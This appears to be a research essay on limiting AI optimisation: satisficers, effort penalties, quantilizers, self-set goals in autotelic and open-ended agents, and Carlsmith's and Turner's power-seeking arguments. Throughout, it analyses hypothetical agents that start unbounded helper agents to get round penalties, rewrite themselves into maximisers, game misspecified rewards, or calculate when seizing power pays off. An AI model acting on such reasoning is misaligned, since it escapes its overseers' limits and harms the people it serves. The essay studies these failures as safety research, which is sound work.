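Sally's problem comes from judging one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start and stick to it, "refuse the first prize" would meet her target without any rewriting. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but in games where several strategies are good enough, she could still choose any of them.

A different reply was that Armstrong had put the threshold in the wrong place. His satisficer's utility rises with every clip, but the agent is indifferent to more once the *expected* number reaches 9. A satisficer could instead cap the number of clips first and take the expectation afterwards. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ clips has an expected value of 10 clips, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it. The other agent counts any win as 9 clips, so the gamble is worth almost nothing to it and it would much rather make 9 clips.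 It also has nothing to gain from becoming a maximiser of clips. Armstrong answered that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and he and his critic agreed that they were arguing mostly about the word. The practical difficulty remains, because a maximiser with a capped goal is the agent that recounts its paperclips.

One commenter thought the main danger was a helper that a satisficer might build, rather than self-modification, because the helper could keep working after the satisficer had met its goal. Suppose the shop's agent has to be 95% sure of selling 500 coats by March. It could spend weeks writing careful product pages, or it could start a second agent with a company credit card and the instruction "sell as many coats as possible". The second option takes a minute and may well reach 95%. When the 500th coat sells, the shop's agent has met its goal, but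 the second agent keeps buying advertisements.

*Mild optimization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, describes satisficing as consistent but not stable. A satisficer approves of its own way of deciding, but it also approves of others, including maximising. The entry doubts that banning self-modification would be enough to fix this, since at many points in any reasoning process, taking the top-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

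### Charging the agent for effort

With the cost term in U₃, the agent is still a maximiser, but stopping early now maximises its score. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, applied the idea to the agent's own thinking. She describes a slot machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1, and pays out only on the player's highest ticket. If tickets are free, the player should keep drawing them until she gets a 1, but if they cost money, she should stop sooner.

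If the best ticket so far is *x*, a new one beats it with probability 1 − *x*, by an average of (1 − *x*)/2. Another ticket is therefore worth (1 − *x*)²/2, and the player should stop once that is no more than the price. At a price of 0.005 she should stop at the first ticket of 0.9 or more, and at 0.02 she should stop at 0.8. Above 0.5 she shouldn't buy one at all. If each ticket stands for a plan that the agent has to use computing power to think of, an agent that weighs that computing power against the value of a better plan will act on a good plan without searching for a perfect one. Kinniment suggests that in some cases the agent would do best to switch itself off after finishing.

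The weakness is in deciding what counts as the agent's effort. She gives the example of a penalty on computing that an agent can avoid by having the work done elsewhere. In the paperclip factory, an agent penalised for its own recounts does best with two, for an expected U₃ of 0.9989. Suppose it can instead start a helper for a one-off penalty of 0.0005, and the helper's recounts don't appear in the formula. As the helper keeps counting, the probability of a million clips approaches 1 and expected U₃ approaches 0.9995. This is higher than 0.9989, so the agent has a reason to start a helper that never stops counting.

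Kinniment finds it very hard to widen the cost term to include helpers, so that it penalizes an agent for everything it delegates, without also penalizing it for all the thinking that people will ever do. She hopes that a flawed penalty might still give some protection, since an agent that acts on the first adequate plan may never search long enough to find the loophole. But she acknowledges that this protection weakens over many decisions. If the agent had a 0.1% chance of finding the loophole at each step, it would have about a 63% chance of finding it within a thousand steps, and once it did, nothing would limit its search for better plans.

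Penalising side effects has a related problem. In an example from *Mild optimization*, an agent that must paint one car pink with as little disturbance as possible might go to extremes to reduce the disturbance to zero. The entry recommends combining a small goal that the agent can clearly achieve, a penalty on side effects, and a way of choosing that doesn't push hard on either the goal or the penalty.

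### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a method, the quantilizer, in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which lists possible actions with a probability for each, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person. As *q* gets smaller it behaves more like a maximiser, but it never takes an action that has zero probability in the base distribution.

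Suppose the shop's agent has a list of 1,000 promotion plans, each equally likely to come from a human manager. One plan, buying thousands of fake reviews, ranks first on measured sales but would bring a £50,000 fine that the agent's utility function leaves out. The other plans have no hidden costs.

| How the agent chooses | Plans it picks from | Chance of fake reviews | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
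| Imitates a manager (*q* = 1) | 1,000 | 0.1% | £50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Best 100 | 1% | £500 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | Best 10 | 10% | £5,000 |
| Maximiser | Best 1 | 100% | £50,000 |

A quantilizer is never more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution to take any given action, so its expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Taylor proved this bound and showed that no other method that guarantees it achieves higher expected utility. Quantilizing also at least partly addresses Armstrong's problem, that building a maximiser is an effective way to satisfice. If human managers almost never build one, a quantilizer will seldom do so either.

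A quantilizer has no stopping point. If its utility function is U₁, which values every clip as much as the last, it will keep making clips for as long as it runs, by methods a person might have used. Quantilizing limits how strange each decision gets, but not how many decisions the agent makes. The number matters because the bound applies only to a single choice. An agent that draws separately from the top tenth every day for a week can make some sequences of actions 10⁷ times more likely than they were under the base distribution. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Kosoy (2018), in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, extended the method to repeated decisions and found that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation, but the extension assumes that the costs at different steps are independent.

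The single-choice bound also requires a ceiling on hidden benefits, as Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the 999 honest plans in the shop example each bring £50 of goodwill that nobody measures, the average hidden effect of a manager's choice is a loss of only 5p, because the goodwill almost exactly cancels the rare fine. The original bound would limit the 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden loss to ten times that, or 50p. But the quantilizer picks from 99 honest plans and the fake reviews, so its expected hidden loss is £450.50. In Carey's corrected version of the theorem, if the average hidden loss is *k* and no plan has a hidden benefit above *c*, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most *k*/*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Here that is 50p plus £450, exactly the loss in the example. Without a ceiling on benefits, only pure imitation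 still has a guarantee. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) concludes that having no ceiling is the realistic case for a fully general autonomous task, where actions can have far-reaching good or bad effects.

Carey also tested the method on three simple simulations in which the reward given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table for ever. In all three simulations, agents trained to maximise the given reward exploited the difference and did badly by the designer's measure, and the quantilizers beat them. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two simulations, including the pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory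 gave a guarantee. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong.

### Whether an agent would stay limited

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that any of this would survive in a very capable system. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it only a little and without building anything that pushes harder. They describe this as a recurring lesson of the research, and the helper that recounts for ever is an example. Their argument isn't a proof, and the failures above are of particular formulas.

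They also point out that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is unsatisfied overall. This weakens the argument that having several goals keeps an agent sensible. Other goals do stop it from recounting paperclips forever, because its time is better spent on them. But if one of its goals is unbounded, the agent never reaches a point where it is done.

*Can we just make it lazy?* also makes a weaker, commercial argument that companies won't build lazy AI because users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests. Users don't want an AI that does poor work, but they may still want one that stops. The shop's owner, who pays for her agent's running time, would be annoyed if it spent the night recounting coats, and she would probably pay for one that works hard and then stops. Companies have the opposite incentive when they gain from "more" themselves, as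 with the time that users spend on their product.

Training may give AI systems goals that nobody intended, and some of these may be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a more recent proposal, suggests meeting such preferences, so that an AI that wants its behaviour positively reinforced, for example, doesn't have to cheat to get it. It also warns that the AI might try less hard, that the approach would not be safe for systems vastly more powerful than humanity, and that in some circumstances it could leave the AI motivated mainly by more ambitious goals. The last risk is what we would expect from the point about satisfied and unsatisfied preferences, because once the easily satisfied preference is met, only the others still affect what the agent does.

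## What does it mean for an AI system to set its own goals?

People chose the goals in the paperclip and cauldron examples, whether or not those goals had a stopping point. The shop's agent chose its own goal when it translated ten product pages during the owner's holiday. How freely an agent chooses a goal can vary across four degrees, which differ in what the agent has to take as given. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while a subgoal is something it pursues only because it helps with something else.

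| Degree | What the shop's agent does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing subgoals | The owner asks for more sales in Spain, and the agent decides to translate the product pages | The goal of more Spanish sales |
| Choosing from a menu | The owner leaves a list of twenty jobs, and the agent picks which ones to do | The list |
| Inventing goals | The owner leaves no list, and the agent thinks of the translations itself | Whatever instructions or training made translations seem worthwhile |
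| Revising a final goal | The owner sets the agent up to raise profit, and it gives up on profit and works to preserve old knitting patterns instead | Nothing about its goals |

Any agent that can plan chooses subgoals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers put an agent in a grid world where a locked door blocked the way to its destination. It fetched the key and reached the destination in every run, but the researchers had chosen the destination. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes the open-source projects Auto-GPT and BabyAGI as agents that "iteratively generate goals, solve subtasks, and prompt themselves". A user supplies the objective that all of those goals serve, so the agents have less freedom than this description suggests.

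### The loop of an autotelic agent

Some researchers want machines to learn as children do, by making up their own challenges. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) survey this work in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They use "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end", for learning agents that represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. These agents are rewarded for reaching the goals they set. An agent driven only by curiosity, such as one rewarded whenever its predictions turn out wrong, explores without setting goals, so it isn't autotelic.

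In the survey, a goal is a pair, g = (z, R). Here z is a compact code for the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. Suppose a simulated robot arm pushes a block along a table one metre long. For the goal "block at 30 cm", z could be the number 30, and R could give 1 if the block is within 2 cm of that point and 0 otherwise. The arm repeats this loop:

1. It observes where the block starts.
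2. It samples a goal, such as 30 cm, using a rule called the goal sampling policy.
3. It tries to reach the goal using its policy, which is the function that turns a situation and a goal into the next action.
4. It stores what happened. Suppose the block stopped at 50 cm.
5. It takes some records from memory and relabels them. The failed attempt at 30 cm would have been a success if the goal had been 50 cm, so the arm can learn from it as an example of how to reach 50 cm.
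6. It scores the records with its own reward function, so nobody outside the agent has to supply a score.
7. It updates its policy and, in the full version of the loop, also its set of goals, its reward function and its goal sampling policy.

Engineers usually decide much of this in advance. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even when engineers have decided how it represents goals, which goals are valid and how it measures success. In the example, the engineers chose the block, the range from 0 to 100 cm and the 2 cm margin, so the arm only chooses which point in that range to try next. Most of the systems in the survey work with goals or reward functions that engineers defined in advance.

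Even that decision often follows a formula. One formula in the survey gives each group of goals the value (1 − SR) × LP, where SR is the agent's success rate and LP is its learning progress, the size of the recent change in that rate. Suppose the arm reaches nearby points 95% of the time, up from 94%. Their value is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. It reaches points in the middle of the table 40% of the time, up from 30%, so their value is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. It never reaches the far end, so the value there is 1 × 0 = 0. The arm therefore practises mostly in the middle. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so the arm also returns to goals it has started to forget. But the arm can't decide that learning progress is a bad reason to choose a goal.

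Some systems learn the reward function too. In one family of methods, a second neural network predicts which skill the agent is using from the situations it reaches. The agent earns a reward when the prediction is easy, so it develops skills that look different without engineers having to describe them, although the engineers did choose to reward that difference.

To invent goals, an agent needs a goal space that can grow. Colas and colleagues note that agents usually sample only from the range of goals they have already encountered. The IMAGINE algorithm gets beyond that range by stating goals as sentences and recombining their parts. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain why language helps in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*. An agent that stores the goal of reaching the garden as a picture might try to change the colour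 of the sky to match, whereas the sentence "reach the garden" leaves the sky out. Words can also be recombined, so an agent that can pick up an apple can set itself the goal of picking up a carrot. But many possible sentences describe things the agent can't do, and it has to learn not to waste effort on them.

Whether an agent sets its own goals also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Agent57 is a game-playing algorithm that chooses, at the start of each round of training, how to weigh the game's score against a reward for curiosity. Its designers didn't describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that if the weight is treated as a goal, and the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, then Agent57 is autotelic, meaning that it sets its own goals.

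### Open-endedness without an agent

In this research, "open-ended" usually describes a process that keeps producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or strategies for a board game. An observer studies the artifacts up to time *t* and predicts the one that will appear at a later time *T*. The error of that prediction is ℓ(*t*, *T*), and E stands for its average. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

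Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* such that E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops studying, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that the more the observer has studied, the better it can predict any given future artifact. A television showing random noise lacks novelty because once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television at random between unrelated channels, it lacks learnability because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

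Neither condition requires an agent or a goal. A running tally of coin tosses, which adds one for each head and subtracts one for each tail, can meet both. The best prediction of a later tally is the current one, and the average squared error equals the number of tosses in between. After 10 tosses, the error is 10 for the tally at toss 20 and 100 for the tally at toss 110, so later tallies are harder to predict. After 19 tosses, the error for toss 20 is 1, so observing more tosses improves the prediction. Few people would call the tally creative. Hughes and colleagues could reply that each observer's choice of error measure determines what that observer finds interesting, and that most observers wouldn't choose one that tracks coin tosses.

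This definition depends on the observer. The same aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which finds nothing new in them. Whether a system is open-ended can also depend on the timescale. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, a system that trains an agent on automatically selected tasks in a 3D world with 25 billion possible variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended.

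Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) give a less demanding definition in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, after any given time, it will at some point generate something new to that observer, so the process must generate infinitely many different things. Counting 1, 2, 3 and so on qualifies if the observer treats each number as new. It fails the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues, at least for an observer who has spotted the rule and can predict every number. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) adds usefulness, meaning that continued improvement in results must keep requiring new information, at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.

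Sigaud and colleagues treat the source of an agent's goals as separate from whether its learning is open-ended. The goals may come from outside the agent, from the agent alone, or from a "teachable" agent that other people or systems can influence. An environment could supply new goals forever to an agent that never chooses one. An agent could also choose all its goals from the same short list, as the shop's agent would if it translated the same ten pages every holiday, and then its learning wouldn't be open-ended even though it set its own goals. No finite experiment can show whether a process will keep producing new things forever, so Sigaud and colleagues suggest measuring how often new goals appear and extrapolating.

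### Programs that write tasks for other programs

Two well-known systems are open-ended in roughly this sense, but in both, the part that learns doesn't choose its tasks. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers to cross obstacle courses. POET starts with one walker on a flat course. It then repeatedly makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, improves each walker on its own course, and tries walkers on each other's courses in case a newcomer does better. It can change the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. To avoid courses that are too easy or too hard, it keeps a new one only if the walker assigned to it scores between 50 and 300 points, and it gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.

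POET produced courses that a walker couldn't learn to cross by training on them directly. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had made and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch, five times per course. A walker needs 230 points to solve a course, but the best scores on the three were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to stop in front of the obstacles to avoid the 100-point penalty for falling.

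The walkers never choose a goal. On every course they earn points for moving forward and lose a few for tilting and for motor effort, by a formula that people fixed in advance. The generator doesn't pursue a goal either. It changes numbers at random and discards the results that fail its tests. Even if the generator counts as part of the agent, the system can only choose from a very large set of courses determined by five features and their upper limits. Hughes and colleagues, who count POET as open-ended, expect it to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation.

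In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) replaced the random changes with language models. One component reads some earlier tasks, both solved and failed, and proposes a new one in words. Another writes the code for it, including the simulated world, the reward function and a test for success. A third compares the task with similar ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. A simulated robot that can move, turn and jump then trains on the task. If the robot fails, the system can change the task and let it try again, up to a fixed number of times.

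In one run, the robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. The robots in this run solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. These counts rely on the automatic success test, which agreed with human judges 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. A longer run of 200 iterations trained no robots and assumed that every task could be solved, so it shows how varied the proposals are but not what the robots could learn.

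OMNI-EPIC's generator invents goals and writes the reward function that defines each one, while the robot takes whatever task it is given. The system as a whole therefore invents goals, but only within one physics simulator and starting from three example tasks that people wrote. The computer scientist Jakob Foerster objected, in Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* (2024), that such systems aren't truly open-ended because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Faldor and colleagues accept that some of the tasks may resemble the training data, though they searched online for the same environments and didn't find them. Foerster's objection is about how long the system can keep producing new tasks, and the generator could be inventing goals even if it eventually ran out of new ones.

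### A language model that sets its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, October 2025) describes a single agent that both proposes and solves its own tasks. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small language model with no special training for the purpose, and had tools to run code and to list, read and write files. It worked in a folder that also contained its own source code. In each run, the agent read the user's message, if there was one, and wrote down a task for itself. It then planned, ran code and looked at the results until it finished, and saved a summary to a file. Its record of the conversation disappeared after each run, so it could learn about earlier runs only from files.

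The system prompt set out this sequence and told the agent to be curious, which meant exploring the folder, summarising its files and writing down its progress. The agent had to propose a task if the user didn't supply one, and could refine, modify or replace any task the user did supply. The paper describes this prompt but doesn't print it in full, which is unfortunate because Nachkov and colleagues found that the prompt's wording strongly affected the agent's choice of tasks.

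When left to itself for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a prime number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that tested for square or perfect numbers. It solved its own tasks very well, but it was much worse at choosing them:

- It didn't explore the folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same files.
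- It sometimes forgot to record that it had finished a task, and so proposed the same one in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the prompt encouraged it to save each task together with the action and the outcome.
- It followed the user's advice to try something newer, but only briefly, because it didn't save the advice.

It also struggled with ambiguous requests and sometimes gave up too early. One request was to find the program that modelled an agent and predict the user's next question. The agent found the list of questions in the code and answered correctly, but apparently didn't recognise the code as its own.

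Nobody gave this agent a list of goals, so it invented its own. Like the holiday translations, these goals were self-generated but neither underspecified nor unbounded, because every program the agent wrote has a clear test of success and an end. Any vague or endless goal would have to come from the prompt. Nachkov and colleagues give "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" as an example of a very abstract system prompt. That goal would be underspecified and unbounded, but a person would have written it.

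The study was small and qualitative, with one weak model, no counts and no comparison with other models, so it doesn't show what a much stronger model would choose. Nachkov and colleagues think the tasks reflect patterns in the training data, where such exercises are common. A similar doubt arises in simulations with many agents, where, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it can be unclear whether agents developed a shared norm by interacting or retrieved it from their training. The influence of training data matters for claims about creativity, but much less for who chose the goal, since someone who takes up a popular hobby has still chosen it.

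A more serious limit is that the agent could choose its task but not whether to choose one. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that Nachkov and colleagues insert task generation as an explicit stage. Other language model agents have similar limits. According to the same paper, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, gets its curriculum from a prompt, while agents in the simulation Project Sid generate local goals within the personality traits and community objectives they are given. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) also gives a reason not to assume that a model left to choose will pick what a person would.

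An agent can also act without instructions and still not set its own goal. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent with a "reflect mode" in which, without any instruction from the user, it watches for changes and starts the corresponding task when a particular condition occurs. The shop's agent might reorder coats while the owner is asleep because fewer than ten are left, but she chose that goal when she set the trigger.

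### Revising a final goal

None of these systems revised a final goal. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues could replace the user's task with its own, but its system prompt gave it permission to do so. Similarly, an employee whose manager says "ignore my suggestions if you have a better idea" is still following instructions when she ignores one. Nachkov and colleagues say that their agent's goals are always constrained by its implementation or system prompt, however vague.

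The agent follows a fixed rule when it updates its reward function and its way of sampling goals in the last step of the autotelic loop, although these updates may also look like revision. The robot arm may abandon 30 cm for 70 cm because it learns faster there, but it still chooses goals by the same standard, learning progress.

It is unclear what would count as really revising a goal, because if an agent gives up a goal for a reason, that reason looks like a deeper goal the agent had all along. Sally, the satisficer who rewrote herself as a maximiser, did so because she wanted an expected nine paperclips, and that want stayed the same. This suggests that no agent can deliberately revise a final goal, because any goal it can give up for a reason wasn't final.

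That conclusion is too strong. An agent could have two final goals, discover that they conflict, and give one up without a third goal to decide between them. For example, the shop's agent might care about both profit and honest advertising, and stop caring about profit after a month in which it couldn't have both. Final goals can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose an agent starts every run by reading notes from the last one, and slightly misreads them each time. After a hundred runs, it could be working towards a quite different goal.

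### Goals that nobody chose

The agent with the misread notes would have acquired an unassigned goal, like the agent in the first section that learned to go where the coin used to be. A system that chooses subgoals, picks from a menu, invents goals or revises a final goal is making a choice, and sometimes the choice leaves a record. The robot arm samples a code for its goal, and the agent of Nachkov and colleagues writes its task down, so researchers can read what each is trying to do. An unassigned goal leaves no such record, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, usually by creating a situation in which the assigned goal and the suspected one lead to different actions, as they did by moving the coin.

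In a similar test, the researchers in the grid-world study of the key and the door removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another layout, the agent could take a path with a key or one without, and it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. If the two paths were otherwise equally good, an agent with no preference for keys would have picked it up about half the time.

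An agent that collects keys near its path may have a weak goal of collecting them, or just a habit that would disappear if it took any extra effort. Moving the keys gradually further from the path would help distinguish the two, because an agent with a goal should accept at least a short detour. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent's situation changes and it competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Hughes and colleagues list this among the safety risks of open-ended AI.

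Self-generated goals can also come from preferences that nobody assigned. The agent of Nachkov and colleagues chose to write a leap year checker, but it did not choose its preference for short programming exercises, and nobody asked it to have one. Suppose that training has left the shop's agent with a preference for clicks. On one holiday it might redesign the front page, on the next start a weekly quiz, and on the next write more dramatic headlines. The owner might see three separate projects on its task list, all chosen by the agent itself. To discover that they all serve clicks, she would have to compare them or give the agent a project that improves the shop but loses clicks.

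## Which kind of open-endedness does the power-seeking argument need?

An agent that secretly serves clicks is a problem for one shop. Arguments that AI could escape human control concern agents that would gain by taking power away from people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, breaks one such argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold:

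1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and will understand what power over people could do for them.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Building ones that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
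4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

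The main support for premises 3 and 4 is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same intermediate aims help with many final goals. Bostrom's 2012 version adds that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue these aims. They usually include survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. Bostrom writes of raising the chances that a goal is realised, but an unbounded goal such as "maximise total profit" is never realised, so in that case the thesis has to be about expected profit instead. This is one reason to define what it means to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument requires such a definition.

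Carlsmith's own version covers only the systems in premise 1, and only when they plan towards a flawed objective. He expects such systems to seek power by default, but he calls this an empirical claim and allows exceptions. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might send electricity only to town A during storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. That could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to get more computers or to stop people from removing it.

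### Removing one sense at a time

All six premises could still hold if nobody ever gave an agent an underspecified task. The number of paperclips is a definite quantity, and money and factories would be as useful to an agent trying to increase it as to one with a vague goal. Vague instructions might make premise 3 more likely by leading training to reward the wrong thing, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

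The power-seeking argument could also hold if no agent ever invented a final goal. Carlsmith's premises require a problem with the system's objective, but they leave open whether a person assigned it, training instilled it or the agent thought of it. An owner who asks for maximum profit and forgets to mention the law has supplied a problematic objective herself. The agent does need to be able to choose subgoals, the most limited degree of choice, because taking power is a subgoal.

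Removing unbounded goals weakens the argument more. If every agent had one small job and wanted nothing after finishing it, agents could still be very capable and people would still pay for them, so premises 1 and 2 could still hold. Premise 4 would lose much of its support because power beyond what the job requires would be nearly useless. Premise 5 would lose more, since permanent control over humanity mainly helps an agent that still wants something from the world years later. Premise 3 would weaken too, because safe systems would be easier to build.

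### How long the coffee takes

Even a small task gives an agent some reason to protect itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, accept his point but add that survival helps the agent only until it has fetched the coffee. They therefore focus on broadly scoped goals, which they define as goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations.

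A goal is unbounded if it has no best possible result, even if it lasts only one evening. A broadly scoped goal can cover thousands of years and still have a best possible result.

| Goal | Is there a best possible result? | How long is survival useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch one coffee | Yes | A few minutes |
| Sell as many coats as possible before 6pm | No fixed number | Until 6pm |
| Keep a store of nuclear waste sealed for 10,000 years | Yes, an unbroken seal | 10,000 years |
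| Maximise total profit | No | As long as there is profit to make |

The nuclear waste agent might be more dangerous than the coat seller, even though only its goal clearly defines complete success. It has reason to guard against every future government that might switch it off or dig up the store.

Agents with narrow goals can seek power too, but within narrow limits. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to lock the ramps away from the seekers, although they were rewarded only for staying out of sight. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of control over useful resources, but the hiders had no use for the ramps after the game ended.

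Carlsmith thinks short-term objectives would help for similar reasons. An agent with little time gains less from plans that require a sacrifice now for a later benefit, such as behaving well until people deploy it. But he warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time. He also expects people to want agents for long-term work, such as running factories and companies, and he isn't sure that training can keep an agent's objectives short-term.

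### Large goals that an agent could finish

A finite goal can also give an agent reason to seize power if the goal is far beyond what the agent can achieve by permitted means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of an agent that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and turned the whole planet into computers to do it. The task isn't open-ended in any of the three senses, because it was given to the agent, other mathematicians could check the proof, and one proof would finish the job.

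The reason to seize power depends on how much it improves the agent's chances. Let *p* be the chance that the agent reaches its goal by permitted means, *P* its chance once it has seized power, and *s* the chance that the seizure works. If it fails, people switch the agent off and it never reaches the goal. An agent that cares only about the goal does better by trying to seize power when

*s* × *P* > *p*

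Suppose the shop's agent must sell 500 coats by March and has a 98% chance of doing so honestly. Even if having power raised that to 99.9%, trying to seize it would improve the agent's chances only if the attempt were more than 98% likely to work. Now suppose the target is 50 million coats, with a 0.01% chance by honest means and a 20% chance with control of the world's clothing factories. Trying to seize the factories would then improve the agent's chances if the attempt were more than 0.05% likely to work. Both targets are finite and have the same deadline.

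The same comparison shows that an unbounded goal may give an agent little reason to gamble on seizing power. Imagine an agent that always wants another coat sold but values each one half as much as the one before, so the values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. No number of coats completes this goal, but the total value never reaches 2. If the agent can sell ten coats honestly, it gets a total value of 1.998. Seizing power is worth it only if the chance of success is above 99.9%, since failure would leave it with nothing. An agent that valued every coat equally and could sell a million after a seizure would accept a chance just above one in 100,000.

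A large but finite goal can therefore support the power-seeking argument as well as an unbounded one, and sometimes better. Having no stopping point matters when it means that much more power would bring the agent much more of what it values. It matters much less when the gains are tiny, as they are for the agent that keeps recounting its million paperclips, because a small risk or drawback outweighs them.

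### The theorem about random rewards

These examples rely on goals chosen to make a point. Turner and colleagues wanted to know what an agent would tend to do if nobody knew its goal. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward *t* steps ahead worth γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most discounted reward possible.

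They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for state *s*, V\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1.

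Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay in the "off" state forever, or stay on and go down a corridor to three rooms, where it chooses one and stays forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The average of one such number is 1/2 and the average of the highest of three is 3/4, so the off state has a power of 1/2 and the end of the corridor has a power of 3/4.

With no discounting, the agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so the corridor doesn't matter and it goes to the best final state. The off state comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings of the four final states, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18, or three quarters. With a thousand rooms, it would stay on in 1,000 of every 1,001 rankings.

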